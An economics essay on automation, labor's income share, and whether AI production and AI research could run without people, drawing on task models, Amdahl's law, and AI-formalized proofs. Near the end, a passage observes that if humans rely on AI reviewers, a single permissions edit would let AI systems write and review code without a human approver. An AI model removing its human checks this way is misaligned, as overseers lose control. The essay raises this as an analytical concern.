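Labor's rising share also depends on machines being unable to do the remaining 10% of tasks. This assumption becomes stronger as machines improve, because the reward for automating those tasks grows. At k = 1,000 and σ = 0.5, a unit of labor costs about 12,000 times as much as a unit of machine capacity. Even a machine one ten-thousandth as productive as a person at one of the remaining tasks would be cheaper to use. The tasks therefore stay human only if machines are almost useless at them or something other than cost keeps people doing them. The effect of σ on the shares doesn't show whether any such tasks exist.

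*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies what happens when automation responds to this incentive. In the model, doing a task produces data that make machines better at it. If the set of automated tasks stayed fixed and σ were below 1, machines' share of income would fall toward zero, as in Baumol's argument. But machines keep learning the tasks that people do. As the price of machine work falls relative to wages, firms automate more of those tasks, and in the limit machines do everything. Wages rise at first and then level off.

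The last part of this process is slow, because a long tail of tasks that machines could do stays with people, who are still cheaper. An observer who saw people still working might conclude that production needed them, when it could continue without them at a higher cost. This result assumes that machines can become good at any task given enough data. Labor's share stays high in the 90% example because that example assumes the opposite.

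A sudden breakthrough would change the figures much faster. Suppose k is 1,000 and machines become able to do the last tenth of the tasks as well as they do the others. Output would jump from 93 to about 1,000. The wage would fall from 86 to 1, because a unit of labor would be worth no more than a unit of machine capacity. Labor's share would fall from 93% to about 0.1%.

The Baumol effect would continue even if machines did every task. Spending would shift toward whichever essential tasks were hardest to improve, such as generating power. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face physical limits on further gains. A task's growing share of cost shows that it is improving slowly compared with other tasks, and in Baumol's time the slow-improving tasks were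 mostly done by humans.

The path of output may not show in advance whether machines will learn the last tasks. In their slides, Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which machines eventually do every task and another in which they never learn 5% of them. Output follows a very similar path in both futures for the next 75 years, although machines' share of income ends at 100% in the first and at zero in the second.

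## Automation and labor's share of income in the United States since 1950

Labor's share of US income since 1950 reflects the opposing effects of automating more tasks and improving the machines. According to Jones and Tonetti, machines in private businesses did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Labor's share of income fell much less, from 65% to 58%.

| Year | Tasks done by machines | Tasks left to people | Labor's share of income |
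|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | 65% |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 67% |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 67% |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 58% |

Between 1950 and 2023, labor's share of tasks fell by about 72%, but its share of income fell by only about 11%. The average human task earned roughly as much as the average automated one in 1950 and about six times as much in 2023. If σ were 1, labor's share of income would match its share of tasks, and workers would have received 19% of income in 2023 instead of 58%.

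These figures come from a March 2026 draft that carries the warning "the numbers may change". Jones and Tonetti released a newer version in November.

### How a language model judged the tasks

The income shares come from official statistics, but no agency recorded which tasks machines were doing in 1950. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature, decided the job was too large, and used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead.

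ChatGPT first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each of five industries and for private business as a whole. Each had to be a task that people could do and that the industry did in 1950 and still does today. For carmaking, the suggested examples were engine assembly, tire attachment and windshield installation. ChatGPT was also told to include management tasks and work that machines have since taken over completely, such as exterior painting.

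ChatGPT then estimated the fraction of each task done by machines at roughly ten-year intervals, giving partly automated tasks values such as 35%. The automation share is the simple average of these fractions across all tasks. Equal weights are correct in Jones and Tonetti's theory because a task's importance is already reflected in the productivity of the people or machines that do it.

The list leaves out work that had no counterpart in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat entering data into a spreadsheet, for example, as a new procedure for an old task. If automation has also created human tasks that are more than new procedures for old ones, people do more than 19% of today's work.

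The levels may also be too high because ChatGPT probably reached 33% by counting a good deal of work that people did with machines. The instructions define an automated task as one performed "without human involvement", but most machines in 1950 had an operator. The instructions for carmaking also include a direction to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably left over from the version for agriculture.

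### Differences between industries

By the end of the period studied, retailers had automated about half of their tasks. Makers of computers and electronics had automated more than 85%, the highest share in the data.

| Sector | Period | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Labor's share of income in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 58% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 35% |
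| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 54% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 48% |
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 74% |
| Software and publishing | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 54% |

Computer makers had automated the most tasks, yet their workers received a larger share of income than workers in carmaking or farming. The Baumol effect could explain this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in the computer industry improved at their tasks at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, compared with 5.5 points in carmaking and 3.2 in farming. Automated work in the computer industry therefore became cheap very quickly. Farming is also a special case because its "capital" presumably includes land, which earns income without doing any tasks.

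### Evidence that tasks are complementary

Jones and Tonetti's explanation for labor's large share requires σ to be well below 1, and they set it at 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. Gechert and colleagues' review of many such studies found an elasticity of 0.3, while Young found 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval found 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ because the studies combine two responses to higher wages. Firms can use relatively more of the tasks that machines already do, which is the response σ measures, and they can also give machines new tasks.

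The estimates still leave a wide range of possible values. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 in their January slides. By July they had switched to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

The share of private business income that comes from owning computers is separate evidence. It rose from about 3.7% to about 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Meanwhile, computing power grew enormously, and businesses gave computers more tasks, which should have increased the share. The fall in computer prices outweighed both changes, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

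This is good evidence that more computing can't easily make up for a shortage of other inputs. It is weaker evidence that production needs people, because other machines, such as robots or power plants, could supply some of those inputs.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They study total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined amount of labor and capital that goes into it. In private business, it grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They divide this growth into two parts:

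productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income × machines' lead)

The baseline includes people's improvement at their tasks and anything that helps every task equally. Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

The baseline estimate starts from output per unit of labor, which grew by 2.3% a year after adjusting for changes in labor's share. Automation contributed to this growth by letting the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. If people give up 1.7% of their tasks each year and σ is 0.3, this effect adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. Subtracting it leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year. Machines earned 35% of income on average, so a lead of about 3.6 points accounts for nearly all the growth in productivity.

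This calculation requires an assumption about which tasks firms automate first. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks use at least as much labor as the average human task. They appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms had mostly automated tasks that used little labor, the baseline could be higher and the lead smaller.

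In this model, automating a task does not raise productivity immediately, because firms switch when the machine's cost has fallen to exactly the worker's. Productivity rises later, as the machine keeps improving. To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti suppose that no more tasks were automated after 1950, while machines and people continued to improve at their actual rates. Machines' share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%, because they would have become better and cheaper at a fixed set of tasks. Further improvements in machines would then have added very little to productivity, and at least 87% of productivity growth would not have happened.

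For the industries whose data start in 1987, freezing automation that year would have removed 20% of productivity growth in computers, 50% in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles. These losses are smaller partly because they had less time to build up. Freezing automation in agriculture in 1950 would have removed 28% of its productivity growth. All these figures assume that machines would have improved just as fast without further automation, although Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers might have worked on different things.

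### If automation was half as fast

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and in the January draft they described it as the key "weak link" in their results. They also used Google's Gemini as a check and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

The growth results are very sensitive to the automation rate. If the rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, concentrating workers on fewer tasks added only 1.2% a year instead of 2.4%. The baseline then rises to 1.1%, nearly all of productivity growth, and machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The March draft leaves the result of the freezing test blank for this case, but by its formula the loss could be as small as a few percent of productivity growth.

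The result also depends on σ. Freezing automation removes at least 57% of productivity growth if σ is 0.1 and 134% if it is 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. In the January slides, which used 0.5, halving the automation rate instead of freezing automation reduced the loss from 134% to 45%. According to a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February seminar, automation contributed "around half" of past growth.

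The comparison between tasks and income is much more reliable. If machines had done 33% of tasks in 1950 and automation had proceeded at half the estimated rate, they would have reached 64% by 2023 instead of 81%. People would still have lost 47% of their tasks, more than four times the proportional fall in their share of income. The exact automation share is therefore doubtful, but only a much larger error would make the two series move together.

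### Why labor's share fell after 2000

From 1950 to 2000, machines took over more than half of the tasks people did, yet labor's share of income rose slightly. All of the decline in labor's share came after 2000. Machines were then taking over the remaining human tasks at about the same rate as before, so faster automation can't explain the decline.

A slowdown in the growth of machine capacity could explain the fall in workers' share of income. In the small model used earlier to show how shares of cost change, with σ set to 0.3, the figures for tasks and income imply that machine capacity grew relative to labor by about 5% a year from 1950 to 1975, 4% from 1975 to 2000 and 2.4% since. If this is right, workers' share fell because machine work was no longer getting cheaper fast enough to offset the spread of automation.

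Labor's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation. Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition and count all income that does not go to workers as payment for capital. If companies gained more power to raise prices, this method would count their higher profits as income from machines and other capital. *Resolving the automation paradox*, a study of how wages can rise while labor's share falls, cites research on another possible cause, population growth, which could affect labor's share by changing the mix of firms and therefore market concentration.

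The mix of industries also affects labor's share of income. Workers receive 74% of income in retail and 35% in agriculture. If a tenth of the economy's income moved from agriculture to retail, labor's share of the total would rise by about 4 points, more than half the size of its fall since 1950, even if no tasks were automated or returned to workers.

Automation may still have played a large part. In a research survey, the economist Pascual Restrepo notes that the US labor share has fallen most in sectors such as manufacturing and retail, and finds wide support for the idea that automation displaces workers. But a change of seven points over 73 years is small enough that any of these other causes could account for much of it. Nobody could calculate the change in the automation share from the change in labor's share, or the reverse, without much more information.

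### Three futures

Jones and Tonetti then extend the model into the future. Automation helps people produce new ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. The outcome depends on whether machines can do the last human tasks.

| What happens to human tasks | Machines' eventual share of income | Eventual economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | 100% | Explodes |
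| 3% of all tasks always need people | 0% | Falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |
| They shrink toward zero but never disappear | About 36% | Climbs very slowly toward 19% a year |

If machines improve as they have in private business since 1950, growth looks the same in all three futures for about 75 years, so an economist could not tell from the growth rate during that time whether production was going to stop needing people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth.

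The futures separate much sooner if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. (Charles Jones raised the figure for 2040 to 13% in slides from May.)

In the future where human tasks shrink but never disappear, the automation share approaches 100%, yet workers still receive almost two-thirds of all income and production needs them as much as ever. In that economy, a rise in the automation share from 81% to 99% would not mean that AI was getting closer to independence from human labor.

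Bayesian Investor thinks even the faster set of simulations is too slow, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, will stay human for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects robots to learn many kinds of work soon, instead of one at a time, and therefore expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

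The historical record can't settle this disagreement, because the data end before AI agents could do a day's work on their own (in 2017 for most of the industries, 2021 for agriculture and 2023 for private business). Seventy years of machines that each did one kind of work are a reasonable basis for predicting the effects of more such machines, but a poor one for predicting what general-purpose machines will do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

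Labor's share could also fall much faster than it has in the past. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labor's share drops from 60% to 45% within a few years, and economic growth rises to 15% a year. Since June 30, 2026, Jones has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, whose institute published these scenarios (Jones's disclosure in *AI与我们的经济未来*, 2026, the Chinese translation of a journal article).

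### Output without workers

The US figures don't show whether American businesses could run without workers, because Jones and Tonetti's method treats every task as essential. ChatGPT listed only essential tasks, and the model's elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, which means that nothing can be produced if any task is left undone. Output without people is therefore zero in both 1950 and 2023, unless machines can take over the tasks that people still do.

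The studies that estimate σ can't test this assumption either. They measure how firms respond to ordinary changes in wages and prices, and no firm in them lost all its workers, so an estimate of σ that fits small changes might be badly wrong for large ones.

The effect of even a partial failure depends heavily on σ. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a newer calculation by Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1% of GDP. A tenfold rise in productivity at those tasks increases output by less than 1%, but a tenfold fall immediately reduces it by 68%. That loss corresponds to a σ of 0.2, and it would be 39% if σ were 0.3 and 8% if σ were 0.5. Failures in tasks that earn very little can therefore reduce output greatly, but the size of the loss depends on σ, which economists know only roughly.

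The model also allows for the opposite error, in which people do many tasks but production could continue without them, because machines could do those tasks at a higher cost. In the future where machines eventually take over everything, they can do every task from the start, though some extremely badly. If the workers left, output would fall a long way but not to zero. In the future where 3% of tasks always need people, output would fall to zero. Both futures start from the same 2023 figures, in which people do 19% of tasks and receive 58% of income.

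## Human bottlenecks within jobs and in AI research

The US figures treat tasks as if each had its own worker. In most jobs, one person does many tasks, so a machine that takes over some of them leaves that person more time for the rest. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) build a theory of automation on this effect in *O-Ring Automation*. They conclude that when tasks are complementary, indices that simply add up task scores overstate how much work people will lose.

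### One worker, four tasks

The O-ring theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the name in 1993 for production in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. In his model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so output is zero if any task has a quality of zero.

Suppose a worker divides a 40-hour week equally among four tasks. Each task gets 10 hours and has a quality of 1. Quality is proportional to time, so a task that gets 20 hours has a quality of 2. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 1. The value of the week's work is the four qualities multiplied together.

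| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Value of the week's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 4 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| 2 of 4 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 4 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 of 4 | none | none | 1 |

When machines do two of the four tasks, the job is 50% automated on an index that adds up tasks, and the employer needs only 20 hours of labor to get the same work as before. But an employer who keeps the worker for the full 40 hours gets four times the value. The second 20 hours are now worth three times as much as the whole week was before automation, so the employer has a strong reason to keep paying for them. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job.

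The employer also loses more than before if the worker leaves. If machines can't do the remaining two tasks, the loss is 4 instead of 1, even though the share of tasks automated has risen from zero to 50%.

The last row shows the opposite error. If the machine can do the fourth task too, production could continue at a quarter of its value without the worker. The employer would still keep the worker, who now spends the whole week on that task and does it four times as well as the machine. The automation share therefore stays at 75% whether or not the machine can do the fourth task.

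The share also doesn't measure how well the machines work. If their quality were 0.5 instead of 1, automating two tasks would leave the value of the week's work unchanged at 1. The share can also jump. Suppose each machine costs 1.4, in the same units as the value of the work. Automating one task adds just under 1.4, so it isn't worth doing, but automating two adds 3 for a cost of 2.8. The employer will buy both machines or neither, and a small fall in their price could take the share from zero to 50%. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may have to automate several tasks together even when the machines improve smoothly.

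These results depend on the worker making good use of the extra time. If more hours added nothing to quality, the worker would have time to spare and the sum of the task scores would be a fair guide. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives plausible examples of workers using the time well, such as a manager who spends less time on scheduling and prepares better for a difficult negotiation. But lawyers who no longer review documents might have less work if clients don't want more or better advice. Gans asks for data on how workers spend their time before and after adopting AI, which would show how often each outcome occurs.

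### The order of the steps

Even an accurate list of tasks and their scores leaves out the order in which people do the tasks. Order matters because someone usually has to check what AI produces. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row, called a chain, and a person checks only the last. For example, a data scientist might define a business question and let AI find the data, analyze them and draft a report. The data scientist would then check the report and present it.

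A longer chain of AI steps still needs only one check per attempt, but it is more likely to contain an error. Suppose AI can do three steps of a job and succeeds at each 90% of the time. Each check takes a person 20 minutes, however many steps it covers, and after a failure the AI redoes those steps. If the three steps come one after another, the chain succeeds 73% of the time and needs 27 minutes of checking on average. If steps that only a person can do lie between them, the share of steps that AI can do is the same, but each AI step needs its own check and the average rises to 67 minutes.

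An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over background research, examples and slides to AI as one block of preparation. A tutor does the same things between questions from a student, so there is less to gain from AI until it can do all of the tutoring.

Chains of steps can also lead firms to give AI work that people do better. Suppose a step takes a person 15 minutes, while AI succeeds at it 60% of the time. If the step stands alone, the person should do it, because checking the AI's attempts would take 33 minutes. But if the step falls between two that AI does well, handing all three to AI takes 41 minutes of checking, compared with 59 minutes if the person does the middle one.

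Demirer and colleagues find three patterns that fit the model. The steps that AI does tend to be adjacent. AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighboring steps. And when the steps that AI could do are scattered, firms use AI for fewer of them. The evidence on order is indirect. O\*NET doesn't record the sequence of tasks, so the researchers had a language model supply it. However, they found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had written down in order.

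The model can't show whether AI will become independent, because it assumes that every chain ends with a human check. In the example above, a company that lost its checker could still run the three-step chain, but 27% of the results would be wrong. That error rate might be tolerable for advertising copy but disastrous for chip design.

### AI-written code at Anthropic

The tasks still left to humans matter most for AI's independence when the work is AI research. Companies often describe progress in this work by the share of code that AI writes. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new production code by May 2026, according to Ghosh's *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026). By October it was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

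*Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (Yang, 2026) reports that Katelyn Lesse, who leads Anthropic's platform engineering team, said in October that Claude writes all of the team's code. The team's members, who numbered about 200 over the summer, design systems, decide how to verify them, and hand the coding to Claude. When the team translated a large body of code from one programming language to another, people designed the tests the result had to pass. AI agents wrote and monitored the components and did much of the detailed checking.

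The code share would stay at 100% whether the 200 people on this team became unnecessary or more important over the next year.

A broader measure gives a much lower number. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The two figures are consistent because writing code is different from leading research. The 26% is a better guide to whether research could continue without people, though Claude may still need human help on projects it leads, and some projects led by a person may not need that person.

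Hiring has moved toward experienced people. Yang reports that junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff between early 2025 and 2026, and from 27% to 9% of technical hires. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. Both findings fit the idea that coding now takes little human effort, while the ability to direct the work has become scarce. The drop in the junior share doesn't show that Anthropic needs fewer people, because the share would also fall if the company hired many more senior staff.

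Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic produces more code per person, closes more sales per salesperson and processes more contracts. They followed the same employees over time and saw output rise as each adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than comparing users with non-users, who may differ in other ways. But code per person measures effort as much as progress, and the rate at which a laboratory improves its models could rise by much less.

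### Why research speeds up less than coding

A calculation known as Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl devised for computers with many processors, shows how much less. If AI takes over a fraction p of the working time and does that work s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the work as a whole can go at most ten times faster.

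| What AI takes over | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 90% of the work, done instantly | 10 times |
| 90% of the work, done ten times faster | 5.3 times |
| 90% of the work, done instantly, but checking it takes a tenth of the original time | 5 times |
| 90% of the coding, done instantly, where coding was 30% of the work | 1.4 times |

The last row matters most for the figures from Anthropic. The formula needs a share of working time, while a code share counts lines. If researchers spend most of their time choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results, then AI could write every line of code and still make the whole only modestly faster. (The 30% is an assumption for the example.)

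AI would have to save a researcher 36 hours of a 40-hour week to speed up their work tenfold. Saving eight hours would speed it up by only a quarter.

Saving time at one stage can also move the bottleneck to a later one. If AI helps a laboratory generate hypotheses faster than researchers can test them, more hypotheses add little to what the laboratory learns, except by giving researchers better ones to choose from.

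However, a stage of research isn't always slow because of people. An experiment may be slow because cells take days to grow or because a laboratory has only one suitable instrument, and those delays would remain even if robots did all the work. Work done in software has similar limits. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码*, describes FormaTheoria, a system from a team led by Tsinghua University that turns published mathematics into computer-checked proofs. Working on independent parts of a proof in parallel was only 4.2 times faster than working on them one by one. One of the system's proofs contained a sequence of results 458 levels deep, each depending on the one below. Adding AI agents or people would do little to speed up such a sequence. The overall speed of research is therefore weak evidence about whether it needs people.

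Amdahl's limit also assumes the work stays the same. Laboratories can drop a slow stage or take on projects that suit AI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible for its engineers. A speed-up means little for a project nobody would have started without AI. If enough of a laboratory's progress came from such projects, it could advance more than ten times faster even though people still did a tenth of the old work.

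### What people did in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Two mathematics projects in 2026 left detailed records that show more closely what humans contributed. Both rewrote long, previously published proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The first was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents completed the Lean proof in 11 days in August. People "wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement", according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. They occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. For example, the researcher Tianyi Peng told the agents to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon, according to Anthropic's announcement of the proof.

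Counting the 29,511 theorems in the finished proof would give an automation share of 100%. But Claude's first attempts had failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. It maps which statements depend on which, so each agent can see what is ready to prove. Claude was doing the mathematics both before and after the move, so the automation share would have been about the same in the failed attempts and the successful one. The researchers' decision to change platforms made the difference, and a count of theorems doesn't include it.

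Once the agents were on the platform, the people probably mattered much less. If Peng had stopped sending instructions on the second day, the proof might have taken longer, but there is little reason to think it would have failed.

Martin and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in a second run, described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. They gave the theorem to 1,000 agents without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than in August, and their proof was a seventh as long. They coordinated through an ordinary shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes for one another.

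People had still prepared a good deal before the run began. They supplied:

- a list of 60 statements to prove, which included the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it
- the definitions that those statements use, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- 47 lemmas that the earlier run had already proved
- a structure of one lead agent and 999 helpers
- the computers, the database and the safety controls.

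Earlier, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They then gave each agent its own virtual machine. During the final run, the software automatically sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining.

In this case, the removal test gives opposite answers depending on when people leave, which a list of tasks can't show. The proof would presumably still have appeared if every researcher had left during those 28.7 hours and the computers had stayed on, but there would have been no run if they had left a month earlier. The 47 lemmas complicate the count further because people chose them as an input, but Claude had written them.

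### What people did in the classification of finite simple groups

The second project was much larger and involved more people. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete, and it fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a 43.1-million-line Lean version of the proof.

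*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, of whom 26 worked on engineering and eight on mathematics (four did both). It also shows the blueprint that Axiom gave the agents at the start. Even if all 31 people had worked all 24 days, their work would total about two person-years, not counting the preparation. By comparison, Han reports that 15 people took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is only one part of the classification.

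The human contribution was tiny relative to the size of the proof, but some of it came at difficult points. The agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that somebody had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a step in a 1986 proof was false. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on the repair, which produced a new theorem building on Solomon's 1976 work, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明* (2026).

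Nobody tried to repair the gap without Lyons and Solomon, so it is unclear whether the agents could have done it alone. A few conversations with two people may have been essential to a proof of 43.1 million lines, or they may only have saved time. In either case, the automation share would be almost 100%, whether measured by lines or by theorems. FormaTheoria has a formal rule that stops automatic work on any doubtful passage and passes it to a person. Counting how often that happens would show how frequently the system uses people, but not what it would do if nobody answered.

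Both projects also suited AI unusually well, because the goal was fixed in advance, a published proof existed, and Lean could check each step with almost no human effort. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, only what formalization can now do. AI also produces new mathematics, but people often still choose the questions and explain the answers. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals accepted proofs by Axiom's system, but researchers had posed the problems and written the articles around the proofs.

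AI research has no equivalent of Lean. A training method that looks good in a small experiment may fail in a large one, and the large one may be expensive. Someone has to decide which results to trust and how to use the computing power. This is a reason to expect AI research to need human judgment for longer than formalization does, although it doesn't show that AI will be unable to make those decisions.

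### Direction by choice

People may also keep directing AI because they want to, and Anthropic designs its products for that arrangement. Its *Building effective human-agent teams* describes teams of people who set the strategy while Claude carries out the work. In a study of such an office's tasks, strategy will count as human work whether or not Claude could have set it.

Enjoyment can have a similar effect. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, another 2026 paper by Gans, studies workers who give unpaid time to tasks they like. An employer can set a minimum time for each task, but can't easily stop people from spending longer on their favorites. Two jobs with the same automated tasks and the same payroll can therefore contain different amounts of human work. Mathematicians, for example, may keep proving theorems because they enjoy it, long after machines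 do it better. Their hours would lower the measured share of work automated even if their work was no longer needed.

In other cases the reason is caution. Engineering managers are still wary, but Yang reports that agents at Anthropic already repair tests without human involvement, and that the company is considering how to let them change the working code directly. InfoQ describes one proposed change to Claude Code that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, a pace that would be hard for human reviewers to reach. InfoQ also reports Anthropic's view that nobody needs a complete mental picture of the code.

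It is hard to judge how fast the human part of the work is shrinking. Human steering in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went from occasional to none between August and November, partly because the models improved and partly because the later run repeated a proof whose milestones were already known. A better test would give the agents a theorem that no one had formalized, with no list of milestones and no lemmas from an earlier run.

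People who lose a skill could come to depend on AI for work they once chose to give it, or the loss could hide that they can no longer direct the AI. If nobody at a company understands its code as a whole, the person approving a change may rely mostly on AI reviewers' reports. The company's records would still show a person approving every change, but a single edit to the software's permissions would let the same AI systems keep writing and reviewing the code without that person.

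## Whether one remaining human task means dependence

A remaining human task can mean complete dependence, as with Rotterdam's lashers, or almost none, as with a person who approves code that AI has already written and reviewed.

The argument that a high automation share is weak evidence of independence has three premises about the tasks people still do:

1. These tasks are essential, so production stops if nobody does them.
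2. Nobody can soon skip them or hand them to machines.
3. The share of tasks already automated is a poor guide to how hard these ones are to automate.

If the remaining tasks are essential and nothing can replace the people who do them, production depends on those people today, whether machines do 50% of the tasks or 99%. Whether it will still depend on them in the future is a separate question, which is why the argument also needs the premise that the remaining tasks are hard to automate. Without that premise, a rise from 90% to 99% might mean that machines would soon do the rest.

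All three premises hold for lashing. Container ships couldn't unload during the strike, no robot was ready to do the lashing, and the automation of the cranes didn't show how hard lashing is to automate. Each premise can be false for other kinds of work.

### Work the economy could do without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, describes an economy in which people still work but nobody needs them to. The model assumes that AI can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. It divides work into two kinds:

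- *Bottleneck work* is work without which output cannot keep growing, unless its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, delivering goods, and feeding and sheltering people.
- *Supplementary work* can stay fixed in quantity while output grows without limit, and its price stays within bounds. The examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

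Suppose machines supply A units of work and people supply a fixed amount, B = 1. If output is A + B, the human work is supplementary. People produce half of all output when A is 1 and about 1% when A is 100, and an extra unit of their work always adds 1 to output. If instead output Y is given by 1/Y = 1/A + 1/B, as in the earlier example with σ at 0.5, the human work is a bottleneck, because output can never exceed 1 however much work machines supply.

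But some bottleneck work is not essential. When σ is 2 (√Y = √A + √B), an extra unit of human work is worth 2 when A is 1, 11 when A is 100 and 101 when A is 10,000. This value rises without limit as A grows, so the work meets Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck. However, if the people left when A is 10,000, output would fall by only 2%.

Restrepo's definition of supplementary work also concerns work that stays fixed, while the removal test concerns work that is removed entirely. An economy might keep growing with a fixed number of judges but collapse with none. The model mostly rules this out because it assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. If a fixed number of judges could serve an economy of any size, each part of a large enough economy would be operating with almost none. But real organizations often need a minimum, such as one engineer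 on each night shift.

Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work. If only people did a bottleneck task, the amount of it would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. Its value would therefore rise until it exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to do the task, and firms would then automate it. Supplementary work may never become that valuable. Suppose the computing power needed for an hour of either power-line repair or hotel reception costs $500. Machines take over line repair once an hour of it is worth more than $500. If an hour of reception is never worth more than $40, people keep doing it, even though machines could.

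People may also keep doing bottleneck work alongside machines, because every hour they work saves some computing power. So finding people at work in power plants would not prove that their work was necessary. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." In the long run, total output is the sum of what computing power produces and what people add, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

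AI could therefore be independent of human labor with 60% of tasks automated, if the other 40% were work such as hospitality and sport. The share might never rise further, because nobody would have a reason to automate the rest.

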